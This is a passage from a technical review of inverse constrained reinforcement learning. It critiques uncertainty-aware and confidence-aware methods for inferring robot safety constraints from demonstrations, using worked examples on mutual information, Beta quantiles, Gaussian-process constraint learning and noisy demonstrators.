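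The reason for dropping the term is doubtful. All the draws come from the same trained weights, so changing the weights also changes the draws' average. Dropping the term also changes what the objective rewards, as an example with two draws shows.

| Feasibility in the two draws | Entropy of the average (dropped) | Average entropy (kept, and rewarded) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
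| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The remaining term, the average entropy, has the same value when the draws contradict each other as when they agree on 0.9, and it is highest when every draw outputs 0.5. The model can therefore reduce its mutual information from 0.368 to 0 by outputting 0.5 on every draw, without any new data. Since average entropy is the aleatoric part of the entropy formula, a term meant to lower epistemic uncertainty works by raising the aleatoric score.

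Putting the dropped term back would not solve the whole problem, because the full penalty is zero whenever the draws agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer. A low score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the learner has seen enough demonstrations.

The extra term may still make the planner safer. It pulls the feasibility of an unfamiliar trajectory towards 0.5, which corresponds to a substantial cost, so a planner with a budget of almost zero will avoid that trajectory if it can. This is a reasonable default for unexplored regions, but it does not establish whether they are forbidden.

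Long trajectories weaken the score in another way. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, and runs on Half-Cheetah last up to 1,000 steps. Suppose one draw gives every step a feasibility of 0.99 and another gives every step 0.9. Each step is ten times as likely to be infeasible under the second draw, but over 1,000 steps both draws put the feasibility of the whole run close to zero, so the mutual information is only about 0.000015.

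### Generated trajectories

The generators are flow networks, which treat trajectories as streams of particles. For each state and action, the network learns how much flow leaves the state through that action. Training makes the flow into each recorded state equal the flow out of it. At the end of a recorded trajectory, a reward of 1 takes the place of the outflow. Because a robot has infinitely many possible actions, the program estimates the total flows in and out from a random sample of actions, and a second network predicts which state came before.

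To generate a trajectory, the program starts from an initial state, picks an action with probability proportional to its flow, executes it, and repeats until the run ends. The label depends only on which generator produced the trajectory, and nobody checks it against the true constraint. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the label as a feasibility of 1 for every trajectory from the demonstrators' generator and 0 for every trajectory from the planner's.

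In the small grid from earlier, every completed run ends at the goal, so the reward is 1 whether the run follows the demonstrated route or goes straight through the forbidden centre. Only the training on recorded states steers the generator towards the demonstrated route, and the network has to extrapolate to states the demonstrators did not visit. If it extrapolates badly, a forbidden run enters the data as a demonstration.

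Xu and Liu argue that the generator learns patterns in the demonstrations and produces trajectories that share those patterns, even when the exact states and actions are new. In one grid, the generator produced a route that was missing from the small demonstration set. The constraint map learned with such routes left out several cells that Anwar and colleagues' method had unnecessarily marked as forbidden. The comparison is visual, and the two methods also use different planners, so it does not isolate the effect of the generated routes.

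Their argument is strongest when the generator recombines pieces of real demonstrations. If one demonstrator moves up in the first column and down in the fifth, and another moves up in the second and down in the fourth, then moving up in the first and down in the fourth must also be permitted, as long as each step's cost depends only on the current state and action. The new route adds a permitted combination that happened to be missing from the sample, but it gives the learner no information about cells that no demonstrator entered.

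When a generated route enters new cells, its label is a guess that similar actions are also permitted. This guess can improve predictions if constraints vary smoothly, but fails if a narrow obstacle lies between two demonstrated routes. Either way, the generated trajectory depends on the hidden constraint only through the recorded data, so it should not narrow an exact posterior, but training treats it as another observation. In a simple counting model with a flat prior, one observed permitted action gives Beta(2, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.24. Adding nine generated copies, which contain no new observations, gives Beta(11, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.08.

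### Results on grids, robots and a highway

Xu and Liu tested the algorithm on three seven-by-seven grids, where the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one in 1% or 0.1% of steps. They also tested it on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with random noise added to the movements. The learner had 10 demonstrations for Half-Cheetah and 50 for each of the other robots. The table compares the algorithm with variational ICRL, the earlier method that uses a Beta distribution for each state-action pair. The results shown are for 1% random actions on the grids and a noise level of 0.1 on the robots. Violation rates for the robots are means and standard deviations over four random seeds.

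| Task | Violation rate, variational | Violation rate, uncertainty-aware | Feasible reward, variational | Feasible reward, uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Grid 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Grid 3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.57 ± 0.21 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 615 | 1,714 |
| Ant | 0.37 ± 0.17 | 0.42 ± 0.17 | 642 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 92 | 400 |
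| Swimmer | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 106 | 177 |
| Pendulum | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Uncertainty-aware ICRL collected more reward than variational ICRL on all eight tasks. Its violation rate was clearly lower on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum but not on the other robots. On Ant, two simpler methods violated the constraint less often than either method in the table. A classifier that separates demonstrations from the planner's runs had a violation rate of 0.31, and an adversarial method that subtracts a learned penalty from the reward had a rate of 0.29. None of these differences on Ant is reliable, because each result comes from four seeds and has a spread of about 0.15.

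Half-Cheetah and Pendulum are also the only two robots on which the planner was strongly risk-averse. This suggests that risk aversion accounts for much of the drop in violations. However, Half-Cheetah also had the fewest demonstrations, which should make modelling epistemic uncertainty more useful there.

Random actions affect the grid results less than the set-up implies. When 1% of actions are random, a ten-move run has a 9.6% chance of including at least one, and most random actions near a forbidden cell don't lead into it. A violation rate of 0.34 must therefore come mainly from a wrong constraint or a poor policy, unless the runs were much longer. The algorithm's violation rates stayed about the same, at 0.09, 0.07 and 0.38, when the rate of random actions fell to 0.1%.

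Xu and Liu ran a more realistic test in a driving simulator based on drone recordings of German highways. The learner had to infer a speed limit of 40 metres per second while random noise disturbed its control of the car. Uncertainty-aware ICRL collected the most reward and kept violations low. The adversarial method violated the limit least, but its driving was too cautious to collect much reward. When the demonstrators also kept a minimum distance, Uncertainty-aware ICRL still performed best, though it collected less reward than before at a similar violation rate.

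These experiments are good evidence that the algorithm often learns better policies than its predecessors, but they are not evidence that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because neither violation rate nor feasible reward measures uncertainty. A policy can violate a constraint less often because the learner inferred the constraint more accurately or too broadly, or because the planner keeps a wider margin. Xu and Liu also report no values of the mutual information, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered it.

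### Removing one half at a time

Xu and Liu also trained two reduced versions of the algorithm, one without the risk-sensitive limit and one without the generated trajectories. Both did better than the earlier methods on most robots, and the full version generally did best, so both components seem to help.

The generated trajectories helped most on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker and made little difference on Swimmer and Pendulum. Xu and Liu attribute this to the size of the state spaces. A fixed number of demonstrations covers much of Pendulum's four state dimensions but little of Ant's 113, so there is more epistemic uncertainty to reduce on Ant. This is plausible, but extra training examples could also help in large spaces by keeping the network from overfitting. Comparing the generated trajectories with slightly perturbed copies of real demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations.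 No reported version removes only the entropy term, so its separate effect is unknown.

A more direct test would vary the number of demonstrations and the amount of noise independently. If each half handles the kind of uncertainty it is named for, the generated trajectories should help less as real demonstrations accumulate, while the risk-sensitive planner should remain as useful. Adding noise should increase the benefit of the planner more than that of the generator. Xu and Liu used three noise levels on the robots but a fixed number of demonstrations for each.

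Their results across noise levels are also hard to interpret because more noise sometimes improved performance. The critic's greater sensitivity to strong noise cannot fully explain this, because some methods without such a critic also improved. When the rate of random actions rose from 0.1% to 1%, the violation rate of Anwar and colleagues' method on the third grid fell from 0.73 to 0.63, and that of the adversarial method on the first grid fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Noise may also have led agents to visit more states, as Gaurav and colleagues suggested for their grids. The improvements may also be due to chance, since the grid results have no error bars.

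For the robots, the demonstrations can change with the noise level. The instructions Jasonxu1225 published with the code describe training a separate demonstrator for a chosen noise level and then recording its runs. A learner in a noisier environment may therefore receive demonstrations that cover different states, which changes its epistemic uncertainty as well as the aleatoric uncertainty.

### What mutual information responds to

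Researchers outside constraint inference have tested such scores more directly, mostly on image classification and regression. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between candidate models rather than ignorance. They compare a learner that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible with one that has narrowed the options to exactly 0 or 1. The first has ruled out less, but its mutual information is 0.28 bits, while the second's is 1 bit, the maximum. The same result holds for a constraint model, whose output is also a yes-or-no probability, so a cell about which the learner has no information can score lower than one whose probability it has narrowed to 0 or 1.

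In the experiments, the aleatoric score also depended on how much data the learner had. In three of four tests with growing training sets, it started high and fell, although the images stayed equally ambiguous. Adding noise by shrinking images to as little as three by three pixels raised the aleatoric score, as expected, but the epistemic score usually stayed low even as accuracy fell sharply.

The split between the epistemic and aleatoric scores also depends on how a program produces its draws. Wimmer and colleagues trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. An ensemble of ten networks raised both scores, so the unfamiliar shapes registered partly as noise. A Laplace approximation, which takes random draws around a single trained network, raised almost only the epistemic score. Dropout is another such approximation, and its split could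 differ again.

### Whether the two scores move together

Scores that measure different things should not always rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) evaluated 19 methods, including dropout. For the twelve to which they could apply the entropy formula, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

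Using two separate methods gave a better result. An image's distance from the training data and an ordinary classifier's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. Uncertainty-aware ICRL is similar because it uses a cost critic and a constraint model instead of two terms of one formula. The high correlations therefore do not apply to its overall design, but they do apply to its constraint model if someone reads the average entropy as noise and the mutual information as ignorance.

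Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, checked uncertainty scores against known values. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets but generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise, which let them compute the uncertainty that remained after any training sample. Across 17 methods, the scores' rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and with the true aleatoric uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.86.

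They found less entanglement than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. When they measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the posterior, the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42. Dropout's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.50, only 0.08 higher. Mucsányi is a co-author of both papers. The later one covers only regression, so it qualifies the earlier result but does not overturn it for classification.

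However, a low correlation is not enough to show that a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because two columns of random numbers would also have a low correlation. In the tests of Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation were not the ones whose scores best matched the truth. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that its model had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation of the methods compared on three regression data sets, and takes this alone as a sign that the model separates the two kinds.

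Most methods in their tests also tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the expected error of the trained model, because they missed the model's own bias. A constraint model can have this bias even when all its draws agree. Suppose exactly one of the three bottom cells in the small grid is forbidden, each with equal probability, and every draw of the constraint model marks the first cell as forbidden. The draws have no spread, but the first cell is permitted with probability 2/3, so the expected squared error of their prediction there is 0.67. Even the best possible prediction would have an expected squared error of 0.22. The other 0.44 comes from treating the cell as certainly forbidden when the probability is only 1/3. On a grid this small, a researcher can compute the exact posterior and run the same check on any constraint learner.

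### When every draw agrees

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, describe how all models can extrapolate confidently and wrongly, so that their disagreement stays low on an unfamiliar input. They trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on a mixture that was one fifth house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the familiar photographs. Their total entropy was higher on average, but many ambiguous familiar images had the same values.

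They also point out that mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$ for $M$ models, so very different degrees of unfamiliarity may receive similar scores. The limit is lower for feasibility, because a yes-or-no outcome has at most $\log 2$ of entropy. Drawing more than two constraints therefore makes the estimate more stable but does not raise the limit.

They propose modelling how common an input is, separately from what the model predicts for it. A constraint learner could do this with a density model over state-action pairs, which would flag an unvisited region even if it were permitted under every draw. Xu and Liu already train a generator on the recorded trajectories, but they use it to add data rather than to flag unfamiliar inputs.

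Training can also remove disagreement that ought to remain. Young trained eight small networks on the noisy version of his two-location problem, where the true mutual information stays at 0.368. Accurate draws would predict 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, but every network learned to predict about 0.5. The measured score fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035. These two patterns of prediction are the first and last rows of the table of draws above, and ordinary training moved the networks from one towards the other without an entropy bonus.

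This collapse happens only when training has a single best answer that all the networks find. Young finds that when many sets of weights fit the same data set equally well, disagreement between linear models is instead proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, which the user chooses. Neither result applies exactly to dropout draws, because they share one set of trained weights, but their spread also depends partly on a setting the user chooses.

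### Tests of noise and of missing data

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more success at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Its epistemic score comes from the disagreement of an ensemble, and its aleatoric score is learned separately. The epistemic score tracked prediction errors, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions. The experimenters also used each score to choose uncertain intermediate predictions to replace with the true values, and the two scores led to different choices.

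The aleatoric score followed human disagreement only on data sets that recorded such disagreement. A constraint learner usually has no comparable labels, because demonstrations record which actions people took, not several people's opinions on whether an action is allowed. Repeated trips past the same cell are the closest substitute, but they mix disagreement about the rule with demonstrators' errors.

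The kind of noise in a test matters too. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for simulating aleatoric uncertainty by flipping labels at random, because a simple hand-written rule could describe that noise perfectly. The robot experiments of Xu and Liu have a similar weakness, since they add noise with the same standard deviation at every step, which a model could represent with one number. A floor that is slippery in some places and unexplored in others would test whether the algorithm can locate each kind of uncertainty.

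In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues tested mutual information on simple models for which they could compute everything exactly. It was a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of predictions, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. They suggest the second result explains why mutual information selects training data well, even when total entropy is closer to the reduction from unlimited data.

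For a constraint learner, this supports using mutual information to choose which demonstration to request next. Xu and Liu instead train the learner to reduce this score using the demonstrations it already has. Training the learner's draws to agree also weakens the signal it would use to choose new demonstrations.

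## Confidence levels and the decision to collect more demonstrations

A learner that measures its epistemic uncertainty can use it to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues present a method for making this decision in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The user sets a confidence level and a desired reward, and the learner infers a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. If a policy trained under this constraint gets less than the desired reward, the user collects more demonstrations.

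### A share of people and the evidence for it

Subramanian and colleagues illustrate feasibility with a car changing lanes. The feasibility $\phi(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is the share of people who would judge it safe. If a quarter of people object to a manoeuvre, they will still object however many drives the learner watches, so the share describes lasting disagreement. The learner doesn't know the exact share because its data is limited, and a Beta distribution over $\phi(\tau)$ represents this uncertainty.

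For a confidence level $\lambda$, the learner replaces the unknown share with the largest value $\phi^*$ that satisfies

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) \ge \lambda ,$$

which is the $(1-\lambda)$ quantile of the Beta distribution. At 90% confidence, this is the value that the true share exceeds with probability 0.9.

Suppose that 3 of 4 people approve of one manoeuvre and 300 of 400 approve of another. If the parameters of each Beta distribution are the counts of approvals and disapprovals, both distributions have a mean of 0.75, but their quantiles differ.

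| Approvals | Mean | φ* at 30% confidence | φ* at 70% | φ* at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A planner that used the mean would give both manoeuvres a cost of 0.25. At 90% confidence, the costs are 0.54 and 0.28. More judgements at the same approval rate would bring the first cost down towards 0.25 but barely change the second. At 30% confidence, the order reverses and the manoeuvre with less evidence has the lower cost, so a low confidence level makes the planner more willing to choose manoeuvres with little evidence.

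The quantile also merges the two kinds of uncertainty into one number. With a flat prior (both parameters starting at 1), six approvals out of six judgements and 300 out of 400 both give $\phi^* = 0.72$ at 90% confidence. A few more judgements could change the first value considerably but not the second. The learner therefore has to use the whole distribution to decide whether to collect more data.

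### A network that counts

In the experiments, a neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional counts for "feasible" and "infeasible". Summing each kind of count over $N$ demonstrations and adding 1 gives the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The distribution can therefore narrow as demonstrations accumulate, which the network in variational ICRL had no direct way to achieve.

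However, the counts can grow even when the demonstrations are irrelevant. If the network outputs 0 and 0 for every comparison with an unfamiliar trajectory, the result is Beta(1, 1), and $\phi^*$ at 90% confidence is a conservative 0.10. If it outputs 0.5 and 0.5 instead, 300 demonstrations give Beta(151, 151) and a $\phi^*$ of 0.46, although they provide no information about that trajectory. Whether the network outputs zeros for unfamiliar trajectories depends on its training.

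Training raises a further problem. It uses the likelihood from earlier ICRL methods with $\phi^*$ in place of the feasibility, so the Beta parameters affect the fit only through the quantile. A flexible network could then compensate for a higher confidence level by changing the parameters until $\phi^*$ is the same as before. The main obstacle is the limit on the counts. Since neither parameter can exceed $N+1$,

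$$\phi^* \le (1-\lambda)^{1/(N+1)} .$$

At 90% confidence, this ceiling is 0.56 with three demonstrations and 0.985 with 150. At 30% confidence with 150 demonstrations, it is 0.998, so the network could represent almost the same constraint at both confidence levels. The confidence level did change the results in the experiments, but the objective alone does not ensure that the level has its intended meaning.

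### When to stop collecting

With few demonstrations, the quantile is low, so the constraint is strict and the policy earns little reward. More demonstrations should loosen the constraint at the same confidence level. The stopping rule is to collect demonstrations until the policy earns the desired reward.

This works if the reward is low because data is missing. Suppose a profitable route is usable only if its $\phi^*$ is at least 0.7 at 90% confidence. If 75% of people approve of the route, the learner needs about 130 judgements. If the route needs a $\phi^*$ of 0.8, no number of judgements will be enough, because the quantile approaches 0.75, but a learner following the rule will keep collecting data after every batch. The learner could detect this by also checking an optimistic quantile. After 300 approvals in 400 judgements, there is a 90% probability that the share who approve is below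 0.78, so more judgements are unlikely to help. Low reward can also come from a badly trained policy, which more demonstrations may not fix.

Repeated checking also weakens the confidence level. A constraint that is too loose tends to allow a higher reward, so the rule is more likely to stop at one. If each of three independent checks had a 20% chance of producing too loose a constraint, the chance of at least one would be 49%. Successive data sets overlap, which lowers this figure, but the 80% confidence at a single check still doesn't apply to the constraint the user finally accepts.

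### Experiments with confidence and data

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks, with 50 repetitions. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robots' movements, twice the highest level that Xu and Liu used. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every task except Pendulum, and the method generally collected more reward than four earlier methods, including variational ICRL. Of 112 statistical comparisons with them, 104 were significant at the 5% level, and seven of the eight exceptions were on Pendulum.

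The next experiment fixed the confidence at 80% and used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. On Walker, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The other robots showed the same pattern except Pendulum, where violations stayed frequent. Using up to 20,000 demonstrations improved results only slightly over 300. In another test on Walker, higher reward targets required more demonstrations, as the stopping rule implies.

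They compared confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on Walker with 150 demonstrations. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward. They found 70% to 80% the best compromise in their tasks.

These results show that the confidence setting controls caution and that extra demonstrations can recover some of the lost reward. They do not test the separation between disagreement and missing data. The hidden constraints on the robots are fixed limits, such as a ban on moving more than 3 units backwards, so everyone who knew the limit would agree on which trajectories violate it. The researchers also kept only simulated demonstrations that respected the constraint, and they list the assumption of infallible demonstrators as a limitation.

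### Does a low violation rate confirm the confidence level?

The confidence level is how often, over many data sets, the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate is instead the share of individual runs that violate the constraint, so it also depends on transition noise and the policy. Subramanian and colleagues therefore compare two different quantities when they take a violation rate below 30% as agreement with 70% confidence.

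Let $p$ be the share of data sets that yield a strict enough constraint. If the violation rate is $v_s$ under those constraints and $v_l$ under the ones that are too loose, the overall rate is

$$V = p\,v_s + (1-p)\,v_l .$$

| Situation | Learned constraint strict enough | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every constraint is correct, but noise pushes 35% of runs over the line | 100% | 35% |
| Every constraint is too loose, but the policy rarely uses the extra room | 0% | 10% |
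| Strict constraints prevent every violation, and loose ones lead to a violation in every run | 70% | 30% |

The percentages match only in the last case. The first case would count as a failure at 70% confidence even though every constraint was right, and the second would count as a success even though every constraint was wrong. At 30% confidence, any violation rate below 70% would pass.

Noise could matter a lot in the Pendulum task. The cart must not move more than 0.015 to the left of the centre, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noise acts directly on the cart's position, a single step from the centre would cross that limit 47% of the time, even under a perfect constraint. The high violation rate on this task is therefore weak evidence that the constraint is bad. Low rates on other tasks don't tell us much about whether a constraint is good either.

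A matching test would draw many independent sets of demonstrations, infer a constraint from each, and compare it with the true constraint without running a policy. The share of sets that yield a strict enough constraint should be close to the confidence level. If the true share is 70%, the measured share would usually fall between 57% and 83% with 50 sets, and between 66% and 74% with 500. The test should also report how many permitted states the learned constraint forbids, since a constraint that forbids everything is always strict enough.

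"Strict enough" also needs a precise definition. The quantile applies to one trajectory at a time, but a constraint is at least as strict as the true one only if it is strict enough everywhere. With ten independent regions at 90% confidence each, the chance that all ten are strict enough is only 35%. The test also needs a cut-off for treating a trajectory as forbidden, because a forbidden trajectory has a feasibility of 0 and the quantile of a Beta distribution is always above 0.

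Subramanian and colleagues checked the learned feasibility on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible. It matched the true labels better than variational ICRL's did on four robots and about equally well on Pendulum. This is useful evidence about how well the method predicts feasibility, but not about the confidence level. A quantile at 70% confidence should usually lie below the actual share, so a perfect match would mean the safety margin was missing.

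Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, came closer to the direct comparison. They used a Gaussian process, which models the constraint's value at each point as a normal distribution. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean makes the constraint stricter, much as the Beta quantile does. They compared the result with the true constraint across a map, after nine demonstrations by a simulated car.

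| Standard deviations added | Confidence at each point | Wrongly marked safe | Wrongly marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.74% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.32% | 58.8% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 0.04% | 66.3% |

The margin removed most of the dangerous errors but closed more than half of the map. Chou and colleagues attribute the closure to epistemic uncertainty far from the demonstrations. These figures come from a single set of demonstrations, so they do not show how often the constraint would be strict enough across many sets.

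### Choosing which demonstration to request

The stopping rule determines how many demonstrations to collect, but not which ones. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar had already named active learning as a use for a posterior over constraints in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025), Qiu, Chiu and Chou use the Gaussian process to pick start and goal positions for new demonstrations in continuous spaces.

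The learner first looks for points where the recorded paths touch the hidden constraint. Like the earlier method that describes obstacles as boxes, it assumes that each path is locally optimal. At each step, it checks whether the known dynamics and limits can explain why the demonstrator didn't take a better path. If they can't, the path must be touching the hidden constraint there. The Gaussian process then learns a boundary through these points.

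Next, the program draws several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process. It finds the point on each constraint's boundary where the model is most uncertain, then places a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary near that point. The demonstrator travels from the start to the goal, the program adds the new path to the data, and the cycle repeats.

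Qiu and colleagues compared this with random start and goal positions. The table gives the share of test points that each approach misclassified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated task | Chosen trips | Random trips |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point mass, box-shaped obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

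The gains are large on most tasks, though the paper gives one figure per task without a spread over repeated runs. The chosen trips also gave better results in tests with a real robot arm, but the comparison was only visual. In the simulations, an optimization program produced the demonstrations and the dynamics were deterministic, so there was almost no aleatoric uncertainty that could have distorted the learner's choice of trips.

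Collecting another demonstration can reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose demonstrators have never approached one cell, and have reached another 400 times and entered it on 200 of those occasions. With a flat prior, the total variance of the next demonstrator's choice is 0.25 for both cells, so a rule based on total uncertainty would rank them equally. But one more observation lowers the epistemic variance by 0.028 at the first cell and by 0.0000015 at the second, about 18,000 times less. Whether to collect even an informative demonstration also depends on its cost.

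### When demonstrators are not optimal

The test for contact with the constraint proves contact only if the path is locally optimal. If a demonstrator swerves needlessly in open space, the known dynamics and limits cannot explain the bend, so the program infers that the path touched a constraint and treats demonstrator noise as a boundary.

The Gaussian process also becomes more certain around the false boundary. Let $X$ be the recorded contact points, $k$ a function that measures how similar two points are, and $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise in the recorded values. In the basic form of the model, the variance at a point $z$ is

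$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1} k(X,z).$$

This formula uses the locations of the contact points but not the values recorded there. For fixed $k$ and $\sigma$, a false contact therefore lowers the variance exactly as much as a real one. The next query goes somewhere more uncertain, and the error may remain. Repeating the same trip could expose the error, since a real obstacle would bend every path but an accidental swerve would not recur. However, a rule that selects queries for high variance is unlikely to request the repeat.

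Measurement noise can make an active constraint look inactive. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, study a related problem in which the constraints are known and the objective is not. With normally distributed noise, the probability that a recorded point lies exactly on a constraint is zero, so a method that requires exact contact treats every constraint as inactive. Allowing small errors in the optimality equations helps when the noise is small, but the resulting estimates are generally biased.

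More data may not remove this bias. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) gives an example in which each observation is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors average to zero, yet an estimate based on the optimality equations does not converge to the true parameter. If a constraint learner has the same problem, its reported uncertainty can shrink even though its estimate remains wrong.

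A result from October 2026 suggests how large the error can be in practice. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) used the optimality equations to infer how far backwards a robot may move, with one demonstration per robot. The true limit was −3 for both robots. The inferred limit was −2.98 for Half-Cheetah but −2.05 for Ant, which rules out almost a third of Ant's permitted backward range. Zhang et al. note that the Ant demonstration fitted the optimality equations less well, though errors in their learned dynamics model could also have contributed.

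*Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) relaxes the assumption of deterministic dynamics. Its demonstrators react to noise as it occurs and plan to respect the constraint even in the worst case. The learner uses the optimality equations of this more cautious planning problem, so it can attribute part of a detour to the demonstrator's safety margin. The method still assumes that the demonstrators' plans are locally optimal, so it addresses transition noise but not mistakes in their choices.

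## When the learned constraint absorbs the dynamics

A careful demonstrator stays farther from a hazard when its own movements are less predictable. A learner whose model has no transition noise can explain this extra distance only by making the constraint larger. The larger constraint fits the demonstrations but suits only machines that move as the demonstrator did.

### A gap that turns into a rule

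Suppose demonstrators walk ten steps past a ditch. Row 1 runs beside the ditch, and each row further out adds two moves to the trip. At every step a demonstrator has a 5% chance of slipping one cell towards the ditch, and after a slip it steers back to its row. The demonstrators accept at most a 5% risk per trip of falling in. The table gives this risk for the demonstrators and for two robots with different slip rates.

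| Row walked | Steady robot, 0.1% slips | Demonstrator, 5% slips | Unsteady robot, 15% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 2.1% | 17% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The demonstrators therefore walk in row 2. If a learner assumes that every step goes where the walker intends, nobody falls from row 1 in its model, so a planner that has to avoid only the ditch walks there and saves two moves. The demonstrators spend just under 5% of their steps in row 1, always after a slip. The ICRL update lowers the feasibility of whatever the planner does more often than the demonstrators, so it lowers the feasibility of row 1 until the planner leaves that row too. The learned rule then covers the ditch and the row beside it. A strict list of forbidden cells, as in the 2019 method, would permit row 1 after the first slip into it, but also the ditch after the first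 fall.

The steady robot could walk in row 1 at a risk of 1%, but the learned rule sends it to row 2. If the passage is only one cell wide, the robot has no route. The unsteady robot, if it also plans as though its steps were exact, walks in row 2 and falls into the ditch on 17% of its trips. Row 3 would have kept it within the 5% limit. If it plans with its own slip rate and applies that limit to row 1 as well as the ditch, it moves out to row 4, one row further than it needs.

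More demonstrations on the same floor make the learner surer of the wrong rule. Suppose it starts with even odds between "only the ditch" and "the ditch and row 1", and looks only at which of the two nearest rows each demonstrator sets out along. If row 1 were open and steps were exact, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ would choose row 2 with probability $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$. Each demonstrator in row 2 therefore multiplies the odds of the larger rule by about 8.4, and five of them give

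$$(1+e^2)^5 \approx 42{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

The posterior then has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, so a confidence level or stopping rule computed from it would not reveal the error.

### Telling the hazard from the margin

A known noise model helps because it changes the behavior each rule predicts. If demonstrators had to stay out of row 1, with the same 5% limit, they would walk in row 3 rather than row 2, because from row 2 they would slip into row 1 on 40% of their trips. A learner that knows both the slip rate and the limit can therefore conclude that only the ditch is off limits.

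If the learner doesn't know the limit, the ambiguity returns. Walking in row 2 fits a ban on the ditch with any limit from 2.1% up to 40%, and it also fits a ban on row 1 with a limit of 40% or more. The tolerance $\psi$ of McPherson and colleagues raises the same problem at the level of single steps. The remaining doubt is epistemic, but further trips on this floor cannot separate the two explanations. Demonstrations on a floor with 0.1% slips would separate them, because demonstrators who avoid only the ditch would move to row 1 there, while those who avoid row 1 would stay in row 2.

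### States from which failure is inevitable

A learned constraint can depend on the dynamics even when there are no random slips and the learner plans with the correct dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The failure set contains the states where the robot has already failed, for example by hitting a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which no action can guarantee avoiding failure. A car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so at that speed every position within 40 metres of the wall is in the tube. If the brakes were twice as strong, the tube would cover only the last 20 metres.

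They first show that a ban on the failure set and a ban on the tube have the same best policies. A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it would lead to failure, and any policy that stays out of the tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside it. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot reveal which ban the demonstrator had in mind.

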